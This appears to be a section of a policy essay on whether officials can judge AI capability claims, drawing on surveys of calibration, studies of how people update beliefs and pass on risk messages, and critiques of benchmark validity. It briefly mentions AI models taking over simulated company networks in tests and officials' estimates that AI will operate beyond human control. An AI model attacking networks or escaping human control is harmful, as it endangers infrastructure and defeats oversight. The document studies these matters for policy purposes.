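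The averages hide the quarter of cases in which the leader is more than 0.5 ahead and full information makes the race safer than ignorance would. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager develop this point in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), using a model in which a small lead may bring only a slightly better chance of winning. They find that revealing capabilities lowers the risk when a rival turns out to be far ahead or far behind, and raises it when the rival turns out to be close. Which effect is larger depends on the race, particularly on how decisive a small lead is. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

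So the advice to a government depends on something the government does not know before it looks. It is also not clear that AI is a race of this kind. A country can be ahead in cyberattacks and behind in robotics, and there may be no single finish line. Some safety work, such as protecting an AI system's weights from theft, may protect a lead rather than use it up. These race models also assume that teams make their safety choices once, but real teams revise them as they go.

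Both papers also leave out the case that second-hand assessment makes most likely, in which a government is confident of something false about its rival. Teams in the papers either know nothing about a rival or know the truth. In the two-team example, a leader who is really 0.8 ahead should keep a safety level of 0.8, with a 20% chance of disaster. If an intelligence briefing wrongly puts the lead at 0.2, the leader will cut safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise to 80%.

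## Experiments with officials, lawmakers and chains of messengers

National security officials are often sure of things that are false. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 of them from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending four military colleges that teach officers of about colonel's rank and civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. Each survey asked for the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The surveys measured calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. When perfectly calibrated people say they are 90% sure, they are right nine times out of ten.

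| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Even when officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, as were both civilians and soldiers, and both Americans and foreigners. When 775 members of the public took the same survey as one of the groups, they did about as badly.

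The officials knew something, since the statements they thought likely were true more often than the ones they thought unlikely, but their overconfidence cancelled out most of the benefit. Friedman scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

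A short warning improved officials' scores. Before the survey, a random subset spent about two minutes reading that their predecessors had been overconfident and that nearly all would have scored better with less certainty. Those officials averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). The difference is about two fifths of what the unwarned officials would have gained by answering 50% every time. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution, so the warning probably did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones.

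Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Some estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chances of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. The bias is only about five points per question, but a capability claim nearly always reaches a minister as an affirmative statement ("this model can..."). An adviser could reduce the bias by also asking how likely the model is to fail.

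These were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman treats them as a measure of intuition. Careful written analysis can instead be underconfident. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found this in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. So the forecasts in an intelligence report may be better calibrated than the judgments of the minister who reads it, especially if the minister has little time.

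### What "likely" means

American intelligence reports express uncertainty with a scale of terms, from "remote" through "even chance" and "likely" to "almost certainly". Friedman had some officials answer with these terms instead of numbers, and they were still overconfident. Under the official guidance, "almost certain" and "remote chance" express equal confidence in opposite directions, but officials were wrong 32% of the time when they used "almost certain" and 12% of the time when they used "remote chance".

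Friedman tested the people who choose probability words such as "almost certain". Readers can add further error, because these words have no exact definitions. If a minister takes "almost certain" to mean 95%, but the analyst's judgements at that level are right 68% of the time, the minister will expect one judgement in twenty to be wrong when about one in three is.

"Likely" is ambiguous in another way when it describes what an AI can do. "The model is likely to take over the network" can mean that analysts are 70% sure it could ever do so, or that it succeeds in 70% of attempts. In the first case more testing might settle the question, and in the second an attacker who fails can try again. Using a number removes this confusion only if the writer also states whether it is the analysts' confidence or the model's success rate.

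### What gets a lawmaker's attention

Officials have to read a claim before they can judge it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and those sent to a control group gave only background on the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group and expert information by 28%, which Schiff and Schiff treat as equally effective. It made no difference whether the email presented AI as a matter of ethics or of economic competition.

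Engagement here means clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. An assistant may have clicked the link, and a lawmaker may attend a webinar without being persuaded by it. The percentages are also relative, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%. The summary of the pair's 2024 article for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, calls the stories "just as persuasive as expert information". That goes further than the experiment, which did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

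The result is still a little worrying, because a story doesn't have to be backed by any test. If stories get attention as easily as expert information does, someone with a vivid but unsound claim about AI can get a hearing as easily as someone with a sound one. The effect may have changed, though, because Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more.

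Lawmakers also learn from each other. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a southern US legislature on randomly chosen bills. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues and changed position when those colleagues did. This makes it less important for every member to understand AI, but a bad briefing to one of those colleagues can mislead many others.

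### How officials revise an estimate

Once officials have read new evidence, they have to decide how far to move towards it. There is a standard answer when both the old belief and the new result follow a bell curve:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, give or take 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's margin is also 1, k is one half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's margin is 2, k is one fifth and the new estimate should be 3.4.

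Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people with this standard. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, of whom 21% were policymakers, 40% worked for aid agencies and 39% were researchers. The policymakers were mostly mid-level officials of the kind who brief ministers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw two made-up study results, and then assigned probabilities again. The experimenters randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the person had expected.

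People moved further toward the new results when those results beat expectations, with about twice the odds of moving more than halfway. But the answers were very noisy. Only 55% of them implied a k between 0 and 1, which means many people moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Within that 55%, the difference between good and bad news was too small to distinguish from chance.

Vivalt and Coville also report that people paid too little attention to how precise the results were, but only one of their three analyses gave a clear result. Another part of the same survey, which points the other way, had 308 people divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one person's choice. Less precise results cut the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 7.1 points that a larger estimated effect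 added. So people do notice uncertainty when spending money, even if they don't work it into their beliefs properly.

Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers and were more confident about them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no clear difference in how the groups responded to evidence. The typical policymaker's bias towards good news was nearly three times the typical researcher's (0.52 points against 0.18), but with so few policymakers this could be chance. The study gives only weak support to the idea that expertise protects people from these biases. In a simulation with the typical biases, someone who read six studies ended up with an estimate that was 9% too high and an uncertainty range that was 31% too narrow.

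How a result is presented seems to matter. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville had members of the public bid tokens for study results of differing precision. Ideal bidders with the same beliefs would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least. Real bidders bid 22 and 17 when the precision was shown as a confidence interval, and 26 and 15 when it was shown as a sample size. Their bids were still far from ideal, but they understood sample sizes better than confidence intervals.

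Officials seem to respond to sample size too. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of evaluations, revised their beliefs when they heard them, and valued larger studies more. The experiment on beliefs had 764 participants in the published version. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials also preferred larger studies, as well as ones from places like their own. But they had no preference between experiments and observational studies, even though a study's design greatly affects whether its results can be trusted. Judging the design takes some training, while a large sample is easy to see. The same is probably true of AI test reports, where the number of runs is easier to notice than the test conditions.

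In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. For comparison, the average effect in the real studies of cash transfers that Vivalt and Coville collected was 4.4 points. The policymakers may have been right, since a local expert may know why a programme that worked elsewhere would fail in their district. But that depends on whether policymakers can pick a good expert, which the experiment did not test.

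### Noticing the size of an effect

Officials can believe a number without responding to its size. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 fairly senior employees at 22 US federal agencies. Each read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the ultimate outcome or only an intermediate one.

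When a programme's impact rose tenfold, the most that officials would pay for it only about doubled. Toma and Bell found that the increase was nearly fourfold when officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, and a little over threefold when they used a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The same aids helped a sample of 500 members of the public, who had started out less sensitive to impact than the officials, and using both together roughly doubled the benefit.

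Officials can have good reasons for not paying ten times as much for ten times the impact, such as a small budget. But the calculator gave them no new facts about the programme, so the change in their answers suggests that difficulty with the arithmetic was part of the problem. The side-by-side result is harder to interpret, because people who see two descriptions that differ in one detail can guess what the experimenters want them to notice. Only 13% of the officials invited took part, and they were probably keener on evidence than their colleagues.

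Both aids would be easy to use in briefings on AI. A briefer could put this year's test result next to last year's, or convert success rates into costs. At $168 an attempt, a break-in costs an attacker $168 with a model that always succeeds, and $1,680 on average with one that succeeds one time in ten. A minister could see from the second figure that a 10% success rate may not be much of an obstacle to a criminal gang.

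### What people pass on

In all these experiments, the officials read the evidence themselves. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied what happens when people hear it from someone else. The study used 15 chains of up to ten laypeople in Germany. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading articles for and against triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

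Most of the information was lost. In one chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, 13 survived the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across the chains, the losses were heaviest in the first couple of retellings. After that, each remaining piece had about a one in five chance of being lost at each step. Government chains usually have fewer than ten people, but they include the early retellings, where most information is lost.

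The chains' messages also grew less alike. At the first position, 53% of the content of one chain's message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position 87% was missing. One chain ended up discussing Greenpeace protests and another breast-feeding, although both had begun with the same six articles. Two ministries that disagree about an AI system may likewise have started from the same test report, and a minister could easily mistake their disagreement for one among the testers.

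The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted imply that about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position in the chain, compared with 11% of the positive ones. The chain calculation for officials assumed that messengers err at random, but these participants lost positive statements more often than negative ones.

Messengers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring points and add to the alarming ones, while those who thought it safer did the reverse. The link was weak (a correlation of 0.25), and the messengers' opinions were recorded after the conversation, which might have changed them. Listeners' opinions moved about 45% of the way from where they started towards the tone of what they heard. That figure may be too high, because the listener's starting opinion was used to calculate both of the quantities compared, which by itself produces some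 correlation.

Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains of like-minded people. A perfectly balanced message passed along a chain of worried people soon conveyed as much worry as they already felt, and it had no lasting effect on their views. This is perhaps the most relevant result for a security agency, where colleagues may share a professional habit of expecting the worst. But it comes from a model with simple rules, and no real agency took part.

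A minister who hears a claim second-hand could still read the original. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether doing so corrects the distortion that builds up as a message is passed on. They had 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, pass written messages about nuclear energy or food additives along 14 chains. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. At the sixth position each chain split in two, and one of the two people there also received the original articles.

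Reading the originals reduced the rate of distortion in the next message to 20%, compared with 61% for people who saw only the previous message. In the nuclear chains, however, reading the originals did not return the tone to its starting point, and the two branches were not clearly different in how negative they were. There were only seven nuclear chains, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. Messages about food additives did not become clearly more negative along the chain in the first place.

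People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on less negative messages, although this was clear only for food additives. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports that stress also weakened the effect in an experiment with the same triclosan articles.

### Do these findings carry over to AI?

Overconfidence probably extends to AI. Friedman found it on nearly every subject he asked about, in judgements of present facts and in forecasts, and there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception. Officials can be overconfident in either direction. One may be far too sure that a model can attack a power station, and another far too sure that it is only a chatbot.

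Findings about bias towards good news are harder to apply to AI capability claims, because it isn't clear which claims count as good news. A model that finds software flaws faster than before is welcome to an economics minister and alarming to the head of a cyber agency. If both give extra weight to what they want to hear, the same report will move their views further apart.

The standard used to judge the officials may also be wrong for AI. Vivalt and Coville told people to treat the new studies as repeats of the same experiment, so the right response was to average the old and new results. In AI, a new result often replaces the old one, because testers have found better ways to use the model or because a stronger model has come out. An official who dropped AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time as soon as the 4.7-month estimate appeared would have been right, though the same response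 would have looked gullible in an aid experiment.

The chain experiments apply only partly to civil servants, who write things down, have jobs to lose, and can phone the person who ran the test. None of this was true of the people discussing triclosan. But civil servants are also passing on more technical material, and I expect a detail such as a token limit to be lost sooner than a story about breast-feeding.

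### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether officials can tell a sound AI capability claim from an unsound one. Schiff and Schiff's emails were about AI, which makes their study the closest in subject. Nakajima gave officials the most similar task, which was to choose between studies of differing quality.

Recent studies of other policies have designs that could be adapted to AI capability claims. *What policymakers want* (2026) describes pairs of programmes to policymakers, backed by evidence ranging from a focus group to a randomised experiment, and asks which they would test or adopt. In *Improving Officials’ Use of Evidence*, Hoyos, Perez-Vincent and colleagues gave Colombian municipal officials information about programmes to prevent violence against women, some with strong evidence and others with inconclusive evidence.

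An experiment on AI could give each official twenty short briefing notes, each making one claim about a model. In half of the notes, the claim would follow from the test behind it. The rest would contain a mistake that occurs in practice, such as calling one success in ten "reliable", treating a simulated company as a real one, or concluding from a test with a small budget that a model cannot do something. Officials would estimate the probability that the test supports each claim.

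The score should be the percentage of sound claims an official accepts minus the percentage of unsound claims they accept. An official who accepts 90% of the sound claims and 70% of the unsound ones scores 20 points. A more sceptical official who accepts 50% and 30% also scores 20, and one who rejects everything scores zero. If the score counted only how many unsound claims officials rejected, a course that merely made them more suspicious would look like a success.

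Some officials would see only the note, and others would also see a table of the test conditions. A third group would watch a recording of the model succeeding once, which might make sound and unsound claims alike more believable. The experimenters could also randomly attribute the note to AISI, a company or a foreign ministry, to measure how much officials' judgments depend on the source rather than the claim. AI researchers should take the same test, because officials shouldn't be blamed for mistakes that experts also make.

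This experiment would not need a huge sample. Suppose officials judge 60% of the claims correctly from the note alone and 70% with the table. If each person's answers are only weakly correlated (0.1), about 50 officials in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Friedman's military colleges taught many times that number.

The harder part is agreeing on the right answers. Testers disagree about what some results show, so the organisers would need to convene a panel from companies, state evaluators and outside critics, and leave out any claim the panel disagreed on. The test would then be easier than real life, where disputed claims are often the ones that reach a minister. Still, if officials did nearly as well as researchers with the table and hardly better than chance without it, governments would have a good reason to start by changing the notes.

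## Surveys of what security officials say they know

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence is what officials say about their own knowledge and their colleagues'. The largest recent source is a survey of 111 American security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026).

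IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked people to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who completed the survey. It collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

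The officials surveyed were unusually involved with AI. Some 93% had already engaged with AI policy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, funded the survey. Officials who considered AI a passing fashion were less likely to be invited, and less likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering more than 70 questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who think AI matters.

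### A community that doubts itself

Respondents had the option of naming the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, and those who did most often wrote about speed. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Respondents described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier, and who assumed they had time to plan.

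Many others wrote about expertise, mentioning a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and a policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several thought this left the government dependent on what AI companies tell it and gave the companies a chance to shape policy for profit. If companies supply most of the expertise, officials also have few other experts to compare them with.

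Some respondents added that the government has no independent way to benchmark leading models. That is too strong in general, since CAISI tests them, but it may be fair for military commands and agencies that want to know how a system will behave in their own work.

Respondents disagreed about which mistakes their colleagues make. One thought leaders had "focused too much on the risk", while another saw AI "getting more powerful and dangerous sooner". A third complained that AI companies promise everything but "their models fail drastically in NatSec settings today". A fourth said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to fit it into military equipment. These views are more compatible than they sound, because a model could take over a simulated company network and still be useless to an army whose data sits in systems that cannot share it.

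These answers are weak evidence of how common ignorance is. The question presupposed a gap, so the answers cannot show how many respondents saw none. IST gives no counts for most of the themes, which its staff identified with the help of a language model before reading the full answers themselves. Most respondents said they were familiar with advanced AI concepts, so the survey mostly records people who consider themselves informed describing colleagues as uninformed. It did not test what either group knew.

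The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from public data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. It suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain the mismatch. But someone who understands the technology well could still rank three other threats higher, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

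### Agreement on dates, disagreement on control

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that professional forecasters give similar dates, and infer that the leap is large enough that different groups can see it coming. But people who work on AI policy have probably read those forecasts. If so, their agreement with the forecasters adds little evidence, because, as Goldman argued, someone who believes whatever an expert believes gives us no further reason to believe it.

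The respondents agreed much less about the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, but the middle half of estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. If a minister picked two respondents at random as advisers, there would be about a one in eight chance that one had said 15% or less and the other 75% or more.

Most of these respondents depend on what companies and testers report, and those reports have not brought them to a common view. Second-hand information may not be the main cause of their disagreement, though. Some of it could come from respondents picturing different outcomes. IST's press release says the question asked about AI beyond human control with no way to regain it, which could mean a rogue program that nobody can delete or a system that has taken over a government. While 87% of respondents put the chance of losing control at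 10% or more, only 26% put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 that high, so many probably had something short of mass death in mind. AI researchers also disagree about this risk. Asking the people who test the models the same question would show how much of the disagreement comes from relying on second-hand information.

Answers about what AI could already do were much closer together. Among the 42 people who took the optional cybersecurity section, 95% said AI agents could already help experts with analysis, and 92% said the agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own. Most of the 42 were cybersecurity specialists, and testers had published many results on these tasks. Second-hand information may therefore produce agreement about capabilities that have been publicly tested, but not about forecasts.

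Some respondents also contradicted themselves when the survey asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI, and of superintelligence after it. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 but a 50% chance by 2030. Two more gave them exactly backwards, which IST treated as a slip and corrected. The question tests how people handle probabilities rather than what they know about AI, and some may have misread the instructions. Still, nearly one in six of these experienced people made errors with a kind of statement common in AI briefings, and Friedman's surveys found officials badly overconfident even when they used probabilities correctly.

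### How the results changed within a week

IST published the report on 2 September 2026 and held a launch event the same week. Its press release and the speakers at the event changed several of the findings. Mauro (2026) collected the speakers' remarks in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

| Subject | In the report | In the retelling |
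|---|---|---|
| Loss of control within ten years | The median respondent gave it a 33% chance | Press release: 33% of respondents "expected" it. Launch: respondents are "very confident" it will happen |
| AI and biological weapons | 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk, and 37% said it will within two to three years | Launch: 70% said it already does, and 33% said it will within two to three years |
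| Risk of catastrophe | Of 56 people who gave both an estimate and an acceptable limit, 45% put the risk above their limit and 16% in the same range | Press release: 61% put it at or above their limit, with no mention of the 56 |
| Rules for AI cyber risks | 93% of those answering wanted some kind of standard | Press release: 93% favoured "mandatory regulations" |

The press release's "33% expected" could be close to the truth by accident, because at least a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 75% or more. "Very confident" is wrong, and lack of expertise cannot explain the error, because the speaker was Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author. People simplify when they speak at live events, and an official in the audience would have had good reason to trust the lead author.

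The biology figures came from Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and they add up to 103%. She was surprised that security experts agreed so much more than the biologists and model builders she talks to. In fact, only about eight people had said that AI was already raising the risk. Her comparison may still hold, since 70% expected a higher risk within three years, but it is based on about 25 people.

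Most of these changes made the respondents sound more worried or more united than they were. Messages in the triclosan chains also tended to become more alarming, but laypeople were passing those on from memory, whereas here the full report was easily available online.

Cybersecurity Dive then reported an opinion as fact, listing among the key findings that the government "lacks the ability to verify frontier AI labs' claims". The evidence was an uncounted group of answers to the optional question about gaps. IST had already worded its own heading much the same way, so the journalist is hardly to blame.

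### The same complaint in 2020 and 2023

*The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2020) warned that senior policymakers, who generally have no technical training, were at growing risk of being "black boxed". Without basic knowledge, they would not know what to ask and might be overconfident about what was feasible. The essay recommended short courses, wargames and at least one person with AI expertise on every senior leader's staff. It is an argument and includes no survey of officials, so it shows that the complaint dates back to at least 2020 but does not establish that it was true.

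In March 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, another US think tank, asked 299 current and former national security officials about the intelligence they received. Kurata describes the results in *The Cipher Brief*. Of the 86 who answered, about 42% had been senior leaders, and one had been National Security Advisor. They most often wanted better intelligence on science and technology (29%), but only 10% named it as the subject intelligence agencies handled best. For everyday information they relied more on the news media (29%) than on the agencies (23%). This finding was about information in general, but it suggests that security officials may learn as much about AI from the news as from classified briefings.

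The officials were also quick to judge a new technology. ChatGPT was four months old and no such tool yet existed on classified networks, but 56% said they would consider AI-generated intelligence insights at least as good as a human analyst's, although only 36% said they were likely to trust them. The sample was again friendly, made up of people the think tank's staff already knew. The survey ran on Google Forms, which some officials working in secure buildings could not access.

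These sources don't show whether officials' knowledge improved over the six years, because nobody measured it in 2020, 2023 or 2026. Officials may know far more than they did and still be further behind, because the subject has become much harder. Horowitz and Kahn worried about officials trusting algorithms too much and about corrupted training data. An official today also has to understand agents that attack networks.

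### Lawmakers and civil servants

Outside the security agencies, many officials say they know little about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 2023, about 500 each time. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. "Don't know" answers about AI's effects peaked at 26%, on international conflict, so on every question, at least about a quarter of the officials must have felt uninformed but given a view anyway. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%.

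British MPs were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), based on a YouGov poll of over 100 MPs, found that only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. MPs who know little about AI can sensibly rely on regulators, but Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reported from the same poll that just 6% believed existing regulators had the necessary skills.

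ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has briefed British parliamentarians on the technology. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) judged that 80–85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. MPs had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and several MPs said that technology firms often lobbied them. These are the impressions of a campaigner, who has some reason to conclude that lawmakers need briefing.

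The account is more useful on how lawmakers judge a source. To support the claim that AI could cause human extinction, García Martínez shows parliamentarians a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, along with the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who signed it. She advises against simply asserting the claim. Her approach relies on two of Goldman's signs, credentials and agreement. Some parliamentarians used another, the experts' interests, when they objected that the company heads might be exaggerating to attract investment. That is a good objection, and raising it takes no technical training. Others reasoned less well. One was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous system, and a staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

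One in three of the lawmakers briefed agreed to support the campaign publicly. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) reports 140 introductory briefings and over 100 parliamentary supporters by February 2026. By July there were more than 125 supporters, according to Fortune (2026). Recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many lawmakers weighed the evidence for themselves, and a foreign government that treated it as 125 separate judgments would be making the mistake Goldman warned about.

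Surveys of civil servants elsewhere mostly ask them to rate themselves. Poland Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Training Urgently Needed in Poland’s Public Administration, Experts Say* reports on a ministry survey of over 8,000 Polish officials, in which about 84% called their knowledge of AI basic or intermediate and 3% called it advanced. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, reports that 59% of the MPs and staff who answered a survey at Zambia's National Assembly said they understood AI's ethical side and 47% its privacy problems, while 92% wanted continuous training. Euronews (2026) reported that 80% of the 3,335 public servants in a Google-sponsored survey across ten countries felt empowered by AI. But someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails can feel empowered by AI without being able to tell whether a test result is sound.

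### Chinese advisers

No comparable survey of Chinese officials or policy advisers appears to be public. In the IST survey, 61% of the American respondents wanted their government to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but there is no equivalent public figure for their Chinese counterparts in a negotiation.

The closest thing to a survey of security officials is China Brief's *Survey*, which questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Of these students, 80% thought AI would do society more good than harm, and 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. Some of them may one day advise ministers, but their views are weak evidence about current advisers.

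Outsiders otherwise have to rely on public documents and statements. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw growing evidence of a shift in how Chinese scientists and officials viewed AI safety, starting with prominent computer scientists and policy advisers around 2020. One of them, Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of human-level AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat a framework published in September 2025 by China's most influential AI standards body as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers there understand AI risks. Readers can't tell from such a framework how much its drafters disagreed, or whether a vice-minister could explain any of it, because it contains only what the drafters were willing to publish together.

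Another problem with collections of statements is that they depend on who chose them. MIRI, an American organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which quotes Chinese experts who are worried about AI. One is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction.

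Zeng also signed the 2023 statement that García Martínez shows to British parliamentarians. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts that statement among the developments that made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranks below economic growth. A British lawmaker and a Chinese adviser who both warn of extinction may therefore have been persuaded by the same statement. But Gao's paper came two years before it, so at least some of the Chinese concern arose separately.

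### Tests of knowledge

Self-ratings may not reflect what people know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, compared schoolteachers' self-ratings with their knowledge and found that the two did not match. There is little reason to expect officials to judge themselves more accurately, especially senior ones whose colleagues hesitate to correct them.

Testing what people know about AI is not difficult. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the public, asked three factual questions, whose correct answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and classed anyone who got all three right as highly knowledgeable. No published survey of security officials seems to have included even a short quiz like this. But such a quiz would reveal little about whether officials can judge capability claims, since an official can know what Anthropic is and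 still mistake one success in ten attempts for a reliable ability.

Longer tests have a similar weakness. *An Analysis of AI Literacy Scales* (Wu, Gießmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 established measures of AI literacy to see whether they would suit civil servants. Most rely on self-reports or multiple-choice questions about core knowledge, and largely neglect applied skills. A government using one today could find out whether its officials can define machine learning, but probably not whether they would ask how many attempts a model needed to succeed.

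## Studies of the claims themselves, and of how often technical experts are right

An official who asks how many attempts a model needed may find that the test report doesn't give the number. Giving officials technical training or hiring more engineers into ministries would solve the problem only if AI tests usually support the conclusions people draw from them and technical experts judge AI well, and there is evidence against both assumptions.

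### What a score is evidence of

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability behind it. The same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, a driving theory exam is a good measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules, but a poor one of whether they can drive.

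A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little help in judging whether differences between models were due to chance. Many benchmarks reuse exam questions, which can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

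These were academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and state evaluators' tests may be better. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so even experts can differ about what is wrong with a benchmark.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), divides validity into five kinds. The last column of this table applies them to AISI's simulated company network.

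| Kind of validity | What the guide asks | The question for Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Does it matter that the network had no cloud services? |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established measure? | Do the same models do best on other respected hacking tests? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | How much of the success was skill, and how much was the accidental head start? |
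| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Would the models succeed against a security team that was watching? |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the result? | Will a minister take "Critical" to mean that an attack is coming? |

The guide's example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They want more evidence before anyone extends the claim to other specialised fields, and find little support for the claim that the model has general reasoning ability. They call their scoring subjective, and another expert might be more generous.

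### Three questions about a perfect score

For everyday use the guide reduces all this to three questions. What exactly is someone claiming? What did they test? Do the two match?

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. This means only that the model passed every part of one test, but a minister who hears it in a cybersecurity briefing will probably think the model can attack any software with a known flaw.

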